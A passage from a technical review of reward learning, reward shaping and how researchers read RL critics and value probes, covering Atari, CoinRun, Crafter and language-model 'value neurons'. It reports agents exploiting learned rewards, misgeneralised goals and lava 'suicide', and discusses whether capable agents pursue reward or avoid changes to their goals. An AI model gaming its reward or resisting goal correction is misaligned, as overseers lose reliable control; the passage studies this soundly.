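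When the reward is exactly A*, the agent only has to take the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 0 in every state. Its discount factor therefore doesn't matter, although it did with the larger potential Φ = 2V.

A reward model only approximates the advantages, though, so the highest estimate in a state may be slightly above or below 0. The paper tested the consequences in randomly generated grid worlds, using a program instead of people to make choices based on regret. It compared agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage to agents that maximised the sum of those estimates as if they were rewards.

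The outcome depended on whether the agent could go round a loop with a positive total reward. If it could, maximising total reward meant never finishing. If every loop had a negative total, it meant finishing even in tasks where the agent should have carried on. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and this rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. In the other two, both did nearly as well as possible.

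One remedy is to include steps after the end of a run in the clips and fix the reward for those steps at 0. This pushed the highest estimates closer to 0 and improved agents that treated the estimates as rewards. Another is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates for that state. This eliminated the performance difference in 90 small grid worlds, but the paper advises against it because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by partial return.

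Where the advantage estimates were good, using them as rewards even helped Q-learning. Over 100 grid worlds, it improved faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward, and fastest with the exact advantage. Designers want this speedup from shaping, but a reward model that has learned A* does not single out the exit as the goal, just as the corridor's advantages do not.

### Why similar choices lead to different rewards

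In both cases, people look ahead when they state their preferences, but the designer fits the reward as if they were comparing partial returns. The advantage version adds γV(next) − V(current) to the true reward, a potential-based term that preserves the optimal policy. Adding V(next) alone does not preserve it, because staying in C then earns 1 per step and is worth 10, while leaving is worth 1.

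The human choices behind the two cases can be identical. When every move succeeds, and ignoring discounting, a clip's negative regret is its bootstrapped return minus the value of its starting state. If both clips start in the same state, that value cancels and both kinds of labeller choose with the same probabilities. What the reward model learns then depends on its inputs. A model given only the state the agent arrives in has to attribute the labeller's preference to that state, so it learns V. A model given the starting state and the action can learn the advantage, but with an unknown amount added for each starting state. Comparing clips from different starting states would reduce those unknowns to one constant if people judged by regret.

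The advantage result also requires people to understand the environment. Suppose a labeller wrongly believes that going left from A leads straight to the exit, and therefore that going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has −0.19. An agent that receives these numbers as rewards will press left in A forever.

Marklund and Van Roy consider three ways people might choose and three versions of the learning method, each of which assumes one of those ways. The table shows whether each combination recovers a reward that matches people's goals, given unlimited data and an agent that knows how the environment works.

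| How people choose | Method assumes partial return | Method assumes advantage | Method assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

"Yes" in the second row means that the reward ranks policies correctly in the actual environment. The advantage meets this condition even though it looks nothing like the original reward. When people judge clips by bootstrapped return but the method assumes they use partial return, the learned reward also depends on which clips they see. If an action often appears in clips with promising endings, the reward model can rank it above a better action.

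The last column requires learning two functions, a reward and a value. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One believed the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same state, because the value of that state then cancelled out.

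If clips always share a starting state, every move succeeds, and the reward can depend on the action, a shaping term can move between the learned reward and the learned value without changing any choice. It is then impossible to determine from the choices whether the learned reward is shaped, even with the right assumption about people.

### Changing how people choose

Real people may not follow any of these rules consistently. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose without changing the reward they had in mind. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on such judgements.) Showing people the partial return or the regret of each clip brought their choices close to the rule the experimenters were aiming for, as did training people to follow a rule. Changing only the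 wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some rules and settings. For one of the rules, the training failed to carry over to a new task, possibly because people were tired.

The amount of value in a learned reward therefore depends partly on the interface, so the 2022 result in favour of regret may not hold for people who see a different question or know less about the task. That result also can't distinguish regret from a rule based on how well things turned out. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, every move in the delivery game had only one possible outcome, which makes the two rules equivalent. At the stuck door, someone who judges decisions should be indifferent between a lucky try and an unlucky one, while someone who judges by bootstrapped return would prefer the lucky one about 63% of the time.

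For language models, people usually compare whole replies to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the rules largely disappear when each reply counts as a single decision. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* similarly notes that, for chat models, training that treats each reply as the only step favours the same replies whether the score is a reward or an advantage.

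The two interpretations still give the score different meanings. Labellers may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because they expect it to lead to a better answer. A high score then reflects the question's value as a step toward that answer, not a liking for questions. The difference would affect training if a designer added up the scores over a conversation. If the fitted scores were too high by a constant, the model could get a higher total by prolonging the conversation.

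### Reward models in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues provide the best-known examples of agents stuck on a learned reward. They trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score, using expert demonstrations and comparisons between clips. They then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons. The frozen model's predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

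In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach the key it needs to finish the level. With the frozen reward model, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues observe that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which they interpret as conflation. As in their example, the agent can achieve the terminal goal, finishing the level, only once, but it can stay at the instrumental goal, the ladder, indefinitely.

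In *Private Eye*, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern of lingering near a goal, but suggest that the reward model rewarded near misses, which they treat as a separate problem from conflation.

The ladder is hard to use as evidence about human choices. In most of the experiments, a program compared clips by checking which had the higher game score. It probably did so for the frozen models too, because they came from the best of several runs, and Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game for the human-trained reward models they examined. The program used only the score within each clip and did not predict what would come next.

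Imprecise timing is a more likely cause. A comparison shows that one clip contained more reward but not which of its 25 steps earned it, so the reward model can assign some of that reward to the steps just before the one that earned it. Ibarz and colleagues link the loopholes to poorly timed rewards. They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, because otherwise new comparisons corrected the loopholes as agents began to use them. If people had judged by bootstrapped return under the conditions of the learning theorem, more comparisons would not have helped, because the faulty reward would already have fit them perfectly.

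The runs with human labellers offer better evidence that people put value into rewards. The labellers were told to judge only what they could see in the clips, but they still tried to guide the agent. They preferred clips in which it seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes, at a rate of 5 to 10%, also contributed to the poor result. In *Beamrider*, the human comparisons worked better than the program's, and Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably because the labellers' shaping helped.

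The clearest cases are *Pong* and *Breakout*, where the labellers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Hitting the ball matters in these games because it leads to points, but the learned reward made it valuable in itself, and agents sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

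## Experiments that read the critics of game-playing agents

Ibarz and colleagues worked out what their Atari agents were pursuing by watching them play. Other researchers have read trained agents' critics directly. Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, did this in a game with no reward shaping. People still drew wrong conclusions about the agents' goals from these critics, so similar errors in a shaped agent need not come from the shaping.

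### CoinRun, a game with one reward

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. Collecting the coin gives the only reward and ends the run, so an accurate critic estimates the agent's chance of getting the coin, discounted by how long that will take.

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. A single network with no memory took in one small image at a time and produced both the value estimate and the action probabilities. To find out what affected the estimate, they applied attribution to a hidden layer. Their method scales all of the layer's activations from zero to their actual levels in small steps and adds up how much each one changes the estimate. The contributions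 sum to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when all the activations are zero. They grouped the contributions into a few features, several of which matched objects in the game.

Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. The method also exposed mistakes. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misclassified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

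Hilton's team tested these readings by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels:

| Network | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | Levels failed at an enemy moving left | Levels failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
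| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly caused the kind of failure the attribution predicted, but it didn't blind the agent completely. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them on 32.20% of levels, more often than the edited agent did, so the edited network must have had some other way to detect them. The test shows that the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, but since the edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, it doesn't show that the agent avoids them because the critic's estimate drops.

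The team warned that attribution can be ambiguous when objects appear together. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give equally good estimates but very different attributions.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, separated the coin from the wall. They trained agents on ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents ran past the coin to the end of the level unless they happened to bump into it. So did the 2020 agent, even though its critic had given the coin positive attribution on ordinary levels. When they applied the 2020 attribution method to the new levels, the coin generally no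 longer raised the estimate.

Hilton replied in a published comment. He agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several doubts about the attribution:

- The 2020 agent had learned on an older version of CoinRun, which displays the agent's speed as grey squares in a corner of the image. The new levels had no such squares, so they differed from its training by more than the position of the coin.
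- The experimenters had used the new levels both to choose the most important features and to measure their effects. A coin feature with a weaker effect might simply have missed the selection.
- If the coin's effect really had shrunk, the network might have stopped detecting the coin, or it might have detected it without raising the estimate. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
- Researchers name a feature after the images that activate it most strongly. Coins can fill those images even if the feature responds only slightly to coins.

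Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates directly, which avoided the problem of choosing features. They averaged the estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor moved it through and kept going right. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value getting to the wall. Neither had learned the intended objective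 of getting the coin.

The difference didn't matter on the training levels because the coin was always by the wall. High values there were correct forecasts, and moving right was a good way to reach them. Training never gave the actor a reason to stop at a wall with no coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place on just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often.

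Another of their experiments produced behaviour that could easily be mistaken for an effect of shaping. An agent in a maze got a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The agent had only ever been rewarded for opening chests, but an auditor might infer that the designers had added a bonus for keys.

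The training reward in these experiments was the intended objective, so if a shaped agent's critic peaks at the wrong object, the shaping may not have contributed. To find out how much it did, researchers would have to compare that critic with one from an agent trained in the same way without shaping.

### Crafter and the reward for health

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a critic trained on a more complex reward. The agent played Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and, hardest of all, finding a diamond. Many achievements require earlier ones. For example, mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. It also gets 0.1 for each point of health it gains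 and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. Health, which has a maximum of 9, drops when the agent runs out of food, water or energy and recovers when it has all three.

The agent was trained using PPO with γ = 0.99 and had no memory. It received a list of symbols describing the nearby map, its inventory and its health, which made it easy to change one part of the input at a time. Naderi and colleagues froze a checkpoint from 10 billion steps into training and recorded 10,000 new episodes.

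They then tested the critic with counterfactual edits. They took a recorded state, changed one part of it, such as removing the diamond, and compared the critic's estimates before and after. For each kind of edit, they used the rules of the game to decide in advance which version should have the higher value. The success rate is the share of states in which the critic's estimates followed this order.

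| Edit | Expected order | States tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the inventories of an early and a late state | The late inventory lowers the value in both | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% |
| Remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both | Highest with both present | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Remove the iron, the stone pickaxe or both | Highest with both present | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Make a ripe plant unripe | Higher when ripe | 1,883 | 99.31% |
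| Remove water at different levels of health and thirst | Water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Remove cows at different levels of health and hunger | Cows add most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

If the critic ranked the four diamond versions at random, the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe would come first 25% of the time. A success rate of 95.61% is good evidence that the critic's estimate depends on whether the agent can mine the diamond, not just on whether a diamond is in view.

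The tests cover a narrow set of situations. The diamond states all came from the moment before the agent mined its first diamond, so they don't show whether the critic's estimates reflect how promising a distant diamond is. The edits replaced the diamond with stone, which isn't quite a neutral replacement because the agent can mine stone too. The inventory swaps produced scenes that the agent would rarely meet, such as late-game surroundings with an early-game inventory. A critic's estimates can be unreliable in scenes unlike those it was trained on, as with the permeable wall in CoinRun.

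A high success rate also doesn't show that the agent wants diamonds for their own sake, and an agent that has learned the rules can still have a low one. Suppose the designers had added potential-based shaping with a potential of 1 whenever the agent faced a diamond with an iron pickaxe in hand. The best policy would be the same, but the value of that state would fall by 1, about as much as the diamond adds. The success rate could then collapse even if the agent mined just as many diamonds.

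Naderi and colleagues found a similar result for stone. A scene with stone and a wood pickaxe usually has a lower value than the same scene without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to mine the stone. Stone is so common that seeing some makes little difference, while having a pickaxe is a sign that the agent has already collected several rewards. The agent had already learned to mine stone by this stage of training, since it was collecting some in every episode.

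### Why the values fall

The critic's estimates were high at the start of an episode, dropped quickly as the agent completed achievements, and stayed near zero for most of the rest of the episode. In one episode, the agent had completed nearly everything except the diamond by step 300. The critic's estimate was very low until the agent found a diamond at step 610, when the estimate rose briefly.

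Naderi and colleagues attribute this decline to the limited supply of reward. Each achievement gives reward only once, and the critic uses the inventory to estimate how many achievements are left. The inventory swaps support this explanation. The instalment agent in the hallway shows the same decline. If the diamond is the goal, the earlier achievements are instalments toward it, and the value falls as the agent collects them. Treating high values as a sign of what the agent likes would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that it dislikes its tools.

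Discounting adds to the effect. At step 300, the diamond was still 310 steps away. Even if the agent were certain to get it, the reward would have added only 0.99³¹⁰, or about 0.04, to the value, less than half of what a single point of health is worth. A value near zero therefore doesn't mean the agent has given up on the diamond or has nothing left to achieve.

### Why some values are negative

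Achievements never give a negative reward, so if they were the only source of reward, an accurate critic's estimates would never fall below zero. Negative estimates must therefore come from the health term or from errors in the critic.

Suppose the agent has full health and has completed every achievement. It can now gain health only by losing some first. If it loses a point on the next step and regains it 20 steps later, the two rewards add up to

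−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018

The best return the agent can get is 0, which it can achieve by walking into lava, because lava ends the episode at once without a deduction for lost health. If the agent starves instead, it loses nine points of health, which lowers its return by 0.9 before discounting.

The health term fails a condition of the theorem on potential-based shaping. The term rewards plain progress on a potential of 0.1 × health, but that potential doesn't return to 0 when the episode ends in lava. If it did, an agent that entered lava at full health would lose 0.9, and lava would have no advantage over starving.

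The agent behaved much as this calculation suggests, and 69.0% of the 10,000 recorded episodes ended in lava. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases. The agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, so it was likely to start losing health soon, but it still had full health in 57.2%. In a state with a value of −0.05, entering the lava gives 0, an advantage of 0.05 over carrying on.

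Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed" and the lava deaths "suicide". The calculation requires only that the agent expects to lose more reward than it gains by continuing, not that it has such feelings.

The agent often had more to achieve when it died. It found a diamond in 35.0% of episodes. Lava ended 78.0% of those and 64.2% of the others, so about 60% of all lava deaths happened in episodes without a diamond. If the intended objective is to complete achievements, these deaths are a real failure and not just a misleading reading. The negative values then largely reflect the training reward accurately, because under that reward a small, imminent loss of health outweighs a diamond much later.

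### What the death penalty does and doesn't settle

Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of −2 for any death, including in lava. It stopped dying in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate ripe plants, the two hardest achievements, much more often.

This is what one would expect if the first agent sought out lava because of its reward, but accidents could also explain it. When the value of continuing is close to zero, the agent loses almost nothing by falling into lava accidentally, so it has little reason to learn to be careful. A penalty of −2 would reduce accidents as well as deliberate deaths. The 71.84% figure would be more informative alongside the share of negative estimates in comparable late states where the agent stayed away from lava.

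The penalty also changes what a negative value means. A death 200 steps away now lowers the current value by about 2 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.27, so negative values could become more common even as lava deaths become rarer. Entering lava is now worth −2, so it is better than continuing only if continuing is worth less than −2. An auditor who read every negative value as a preference for ending the episode would be wrong about the second agent.

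Isolating the effect of the health term would require training an agent on achievements alone. Its correct values would never be negative, but it might still die in lava often, because it would have no reason to avoid lava once it expected no more reward. Training that agent would also help with the water test. Water can decide whether an agent at a health of 2 regains seven points or loses its last two, a difference of up to 0.9 in health rewards before discounting. Water also keeps the agent alive to complete more achievements, and the success rate of 82.25% doesn't separate these two effects.

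Both agents came from a single training run with the same random seed. The published margins of error, such as 94.92% to 96.27% for the diamond test, measure how much the result varies between recorded states, not between separately trained agents. A different seed would not change the arithmetic of the health reward, but it might change how often lava deaths occur.

The two runs differed in more than the penalty. The first agent's learning rate fell gradually over a planned 100 billion steps and the second agent's over 10 billion, so the agents were at different points in their schedules at 10 billion steps. The first agent was also still improving, and by 100 billion steps, without any penalty, its success rate had risen from 30.5% to 41.7% for diamonds and from 20.3% to 52.8% for eating plants.

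### Agents with curiosity bonuses

The Crafter study changed a penalty but didn't test exploration bonuses, which can stay in a critic's values for as long as the agent expects to collect them. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five CoinRun agents with and without such bonuses. The DQN and PPO agents had none. The other three got a bonus for seeing things they predicted badly. One used an intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which predicts what the next image will contain. Another used random network distillation (RND), in which one network is trained to match the outputs of a second network with random weights and does worst on unfamiliar images. The last combined RND with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

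At five points in training, Pandev mapped the parts of the image that most affected each network. Trajectory entropy separately measured how varied the agent's experience was.

| Agent | Curiosity bonus | Coverage | Trajectory entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 28.1% | 3.73 |
| PPO | No | 31.5% | 4.01 |
| RND | Yes | 33.0% | 4.38 |
| Transformer with RND | Yes | 35.2% | 4.67 |
| ICM | Yes | 37.6% | 4.91 |

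Pandev concludes that curiosity leads to broader attention, more exploration and better internal representations. All three agents with bonuses score higher than the two without, but the agents also differ in their learning algorithms, and one has a different architecture. DQN and PPO, which have no bonus, differ by 3.4 percentage points in coverage, while PPO and RND, which has one, differ by only 1.5. With one figure for each agent, we can't tell whether a gap that small would appear again in a second training run.

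The evidence about internal representations is even more indirect. Pandev trained a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on the frames that each agent had seen. An agent that explores more will supply more varied frames, so the results may reflect where the agent went rather than how its own network represents the game.

Each agent also trained for only 1 million steps on 10 levels. Hilton's team had found that agents trained on few levels are hard to interpret. With 100 training levels, the value estimate rose smoothly during a run, as if the network had memorised how long each level took, and its features often focused on irrelevant background objects. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, rated on average about 20% of features as interpretable with 100 training levels and about 84% with 100,000,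 though they disagreed a good deal.

Pandev's comparison doesn't include critic values, so it can't show how a curiosity bonus changes them. A direct test would be to train the same network several times with the same algorithm, with and without the bonus, and compare the critics' estimates on the same images.

### Does the critic express the agent's goal?

Even an accurate critic may be poor evidence of an agent's goal. In CoinRun, the critic assigned a high value to the spot in front of the wall, but the actor went straight past it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of one small agent or a reason not to infer goals from critics at all.

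Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward, using algorithms such as PPO, does not generally produce an agent that pursues reward. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. The agent won't start to care about reward unless thoughts about reward were already guiding its behaviour. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

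Turner mentions reward shaping as the most prominent exception to the habit of treating reward as a statement of what is good. Designers who use shaping already treat part of the reward as a training tool. If all reward is only a training tool, a perfect critic predicts something the agent may not be pursuing, with or without shaping.

Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward, in reply to the common objection that it selects for agents that get a lot of reward. The maze with red doors is one example. CoinRun is another, because running to the right correlated with reward on every training level.

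Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He expects that, in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will favour it over time. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent doesn't try everything, and that this matters. Christiano answered that this would lead an agent to pursue the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes responded that they might need to match only in the agent's early experience. He said the agent may then come to want task completion, reward or both, and that a capable agent that mostly wants to complete the task might avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

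Reward shaping deliberately violates Christiano's condition by rewarding things other than completing the task. If Christiano is right, an agent trained with shaping should learn to pursue the shaping rewards as well. This doesn't change the best policy when the shaping is potential-based, but it does with Crafter's health term. The lava deaths are at least consistent with an agent that responds to the reward it receives. They don't refute Turner, though, since past rewards could also have strengthened a habit of entering lava when food runs low.

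Charlie Steiner suggested an experiment in which an agent does a simple task in a grid, and an automatic system then sets a row of buttons elsewhere to show whether the agent succeeded. The reward depends only on the buttons. Steiner predicted that the agent would almost never learn to tamper with them if pressing them at random usually gave a very bad reward. If random presses did little harm, he expected a sizeable share of agents to learn to set the buttons themselves and neglect the task. The experiment could help show whether agents pursue reward, and whether that depends on what they happen to try during training.

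Other researchers objected less to the argument than to how new or general it was. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that their paper already contained the main point. Richard Ngo proposed separating the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. In those terms, a critic estimates progress toward the algorithm's target, which the policy may or may not share. In 2023, Turner limited the claim to PPO and similar methods that learn without a model of the environment. In 2025, Turner added that language models might think about reward early in reinforcement learning because of their previous training on text, and that training on human feedback might strengthen such thoughts.

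Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, gives critics a much more important role in agents that plan ahead. Such an agent has to judge a plan before it receives any reward for it, so it relies on its learned value function. Training pushes the value function toward the reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations, where a creative planner will end up. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they act on their learned values, which count against taking it. Some people with an addiction take medication that makes the drug less rewarding.

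If a planner's choices depend on its critic in this way, reading the critic is a sensible way to look for the planner's goals. *Human preferences as RL critic values* goes further and proposes that a system's values are simpler to read and edit in the critic than in the rest of the network. One commenter, also using drugs as an example, objected that someone who has never tried heroin doesn't want it, even though they would find it highly rewarding, and argued that this preference is stored in the actor. The post's author replied that both the actor and the critic store it, and that the critic directly controls the choice when a person thinks through the consequences before acting.

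Much of this disagreement depends on how the agent uses its critic. The PPO agents in CoinRun and Crafter can act without a critic after training, so the critic's estimates are only indirect evidence of what they will do. A planner that used the same CoinRun critic to choose where to go would probably have stopped in front of the wall, and the peak in the critic's value estimates there would have correctly indicated its goal.

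A planner can also turn a harmless shaping term into a real change of goal. The corridor critic trained with Φ = 2V has values of −0.81, −0.9 and −1 in A, B and C. A planner in B that looks one step ahead and counts both the shaped reward for the step and the value of the next cell gets −0.9 for going right and −0.99 for staying, so it heads for the exit. If it counts only the value of the next cell, as someone would when reading the critic as a map of the agent's goal, it prefers A to C, so it walks to the end of the corridor farthest from the exit and stays there.

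## Probes for value and goals in hidden activations

A network that runs without a critic may still estimate value in its hidden activations, and researchers look for that estimate with value probes. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The experimenter chooses which reward the probe learns to predict, and it doesn't have to be the one that trained the network. For example, they can probe for unshaped reward in an agent trained on shaped reward, or the reverse, and both probes may work.

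### Why a probe can't separate V from V − Φ

Write h for the list of activations, and suppose that linear probes with weights v and u predict the unshaped value V and the potential Φ:

V = v · h

Φ = u · h

Subtracting one from the other gives

V − Φ = (v − u) · h

If a linear probe with weights v predicts the value V, and another with weights u predicts the potential Φ, then a third with weights v − u predicts the shaped value V − Φ just as well. A successful probe for either V or V − Φ therefore doesn't show which one the agent uses.

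This argument rests on algebra rather than experiment, and it assumes that Φ is linear in the activations. That is often plausible, because designers tend to build potentials from things the agent has to perceive anyway, such as its distance from the goal. Suppose the network in the corridor example has one activation per cell, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then fit the unshaped values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the instalment agent's values 0.36, 0.2 and 0, or any other three numbers. A good fit therefore shows only that the network represents which cell the agent is in.

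Experimenters can guard against probes that would fit any labels by checking that a probe does worse on arbitrary labels than on real ones. This check doesn't help to choose between the unshaped value V and the shaped value V − Φ, since both are sensible functions of the state. If Φ = 2V, for example, the shaped value is −V, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other once its output is negated.

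A probe that fails to predict V can be more informative than one that succeeds. A critic's last step is usually a weighted sum, so if the critic has learned the value under a shaped reward, V − Φ has to be linear in the activations just before the output. If a linear probe on those activations predicts V − Φ well and V badly, that is some evidence that the network computes the shaped value. A nonlinear probe makes this test weaker because it can do part of the calculation itself.

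Researchers can edit the activations and check whether the agent acts differently. An edit that raises V and Φ by the same amount leaves V − Φ unchanged, so if behaviour changes, the agent isn't relying on V − Φ alone. If behaviour stays the same, the agent may be relying on V − Φ, or it may use neither V nor V − Φ, because an actor only needs to compare the actions available in one state, and potential-based shaping doesn't alter their advantages. Behaviour can also change because the edit disturbs other information. In the one-activation-per-cell network, any edit that raises the value estimate also disturbs the network's record of the agent's position.

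### Value in a Pong agent

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for value in PPO agents that played two-player Pong, with separate networks for the actor and the critic. They trained one kind of probe on the critic's output. The other kind had no labels and relied on the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. With f for the probe's output, s for the game as one player sees it and s′ for the same moment from the other side, training minimised

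(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first term makes the two outputs opposite. The second, with weight α, pushes them toward 1 and −1, because otherwise the probe could output 0 every time.

The probe trained without labels found something like value in the critic's late layers. In the actor, it found which side of the court the ball was on or approaching. Only the probe trained with labels recovered value from the actor.

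The ball's side satisfies the formula because it flips when the players swap places, just as value does. A shaped value also satisfies it if the potential flips. The ball's position is a natural potential for Pong, since a designer might reward the agent for getting the ball into the other half. The unlabelled probe could then return V, Φ or V − Φ, depending on which stands out most in the activations. The labelled probe would instead follow the reward the critic had learned, including any shaping.

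Dumas and colleagues call their work an initial exploration. They didn't measure how closely the probes matched the actual returns, and the critic gave mostly even values until the ball had passed the agent. In the discussion, one reader felt that training probes on the true reward was "cheating" and suggested looking at how a feature affects behaviour.

### Value neurons in language models

Xu and colleagues, whose probe predicts whether a language model will answer correctly, did intervene on the activations. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. They ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. With less than 1% of the neurons left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining neurons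 "value neurons".

The predictions were only moderately good. Xu and colleagues score them by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the probe averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, at whichever level of pruning worked best. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. Some of the apparent value signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is. At the end of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

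For the intervention, they set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH500, a set of maths problems. The unedited model solves 75.2% of them. For comparison, they also zeroed random neurons, neurons from a probe for the next token, and neurons that Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, rates as important.

| Layer edited | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda neurons |
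|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on school maths and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy changed much less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

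The length of the answers could also explain the difference. A maths solution has many steps, while a recalled fact takes a few words. If the edit added a 1% chance at each step of an error that ruins the answer, it would halve the success rate of a 70-step solution and barely affect a one-step answer. A fairer comparison would use factual tasks with long answers. The recall tests also covered only layer 2, and the damage to maths was far worse in layer 5.

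Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and the selected ones may overlap with coordinates with unusually large activations, which a model could need for reasons unrelated to reward. They zeroed several kinds of outlier coordinate in layer 2. The most damaging kind lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, so these outliers don't account for most of the drop to 37.0%. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report its results.

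Their second probe, for TD errors, identifies what they call "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells associated with reward prediction errors. They trained and tested it only on paragraphs that changed the discounted chance of success by more than 0.3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers. Even so, using the best layer's probe to choose among four possible continuations after each paragraph gave an average accuracy of 72.3% over three models, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative.

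Adding potential-based shaping to the correctness reward would distort the value probe's targets but not the TD errors, so the TD-error probe couldn't reveal whether the shaping was there. A bonus for short answers, which isn't potential-based, could change both probes' targets.

### Predicted success as a forecast

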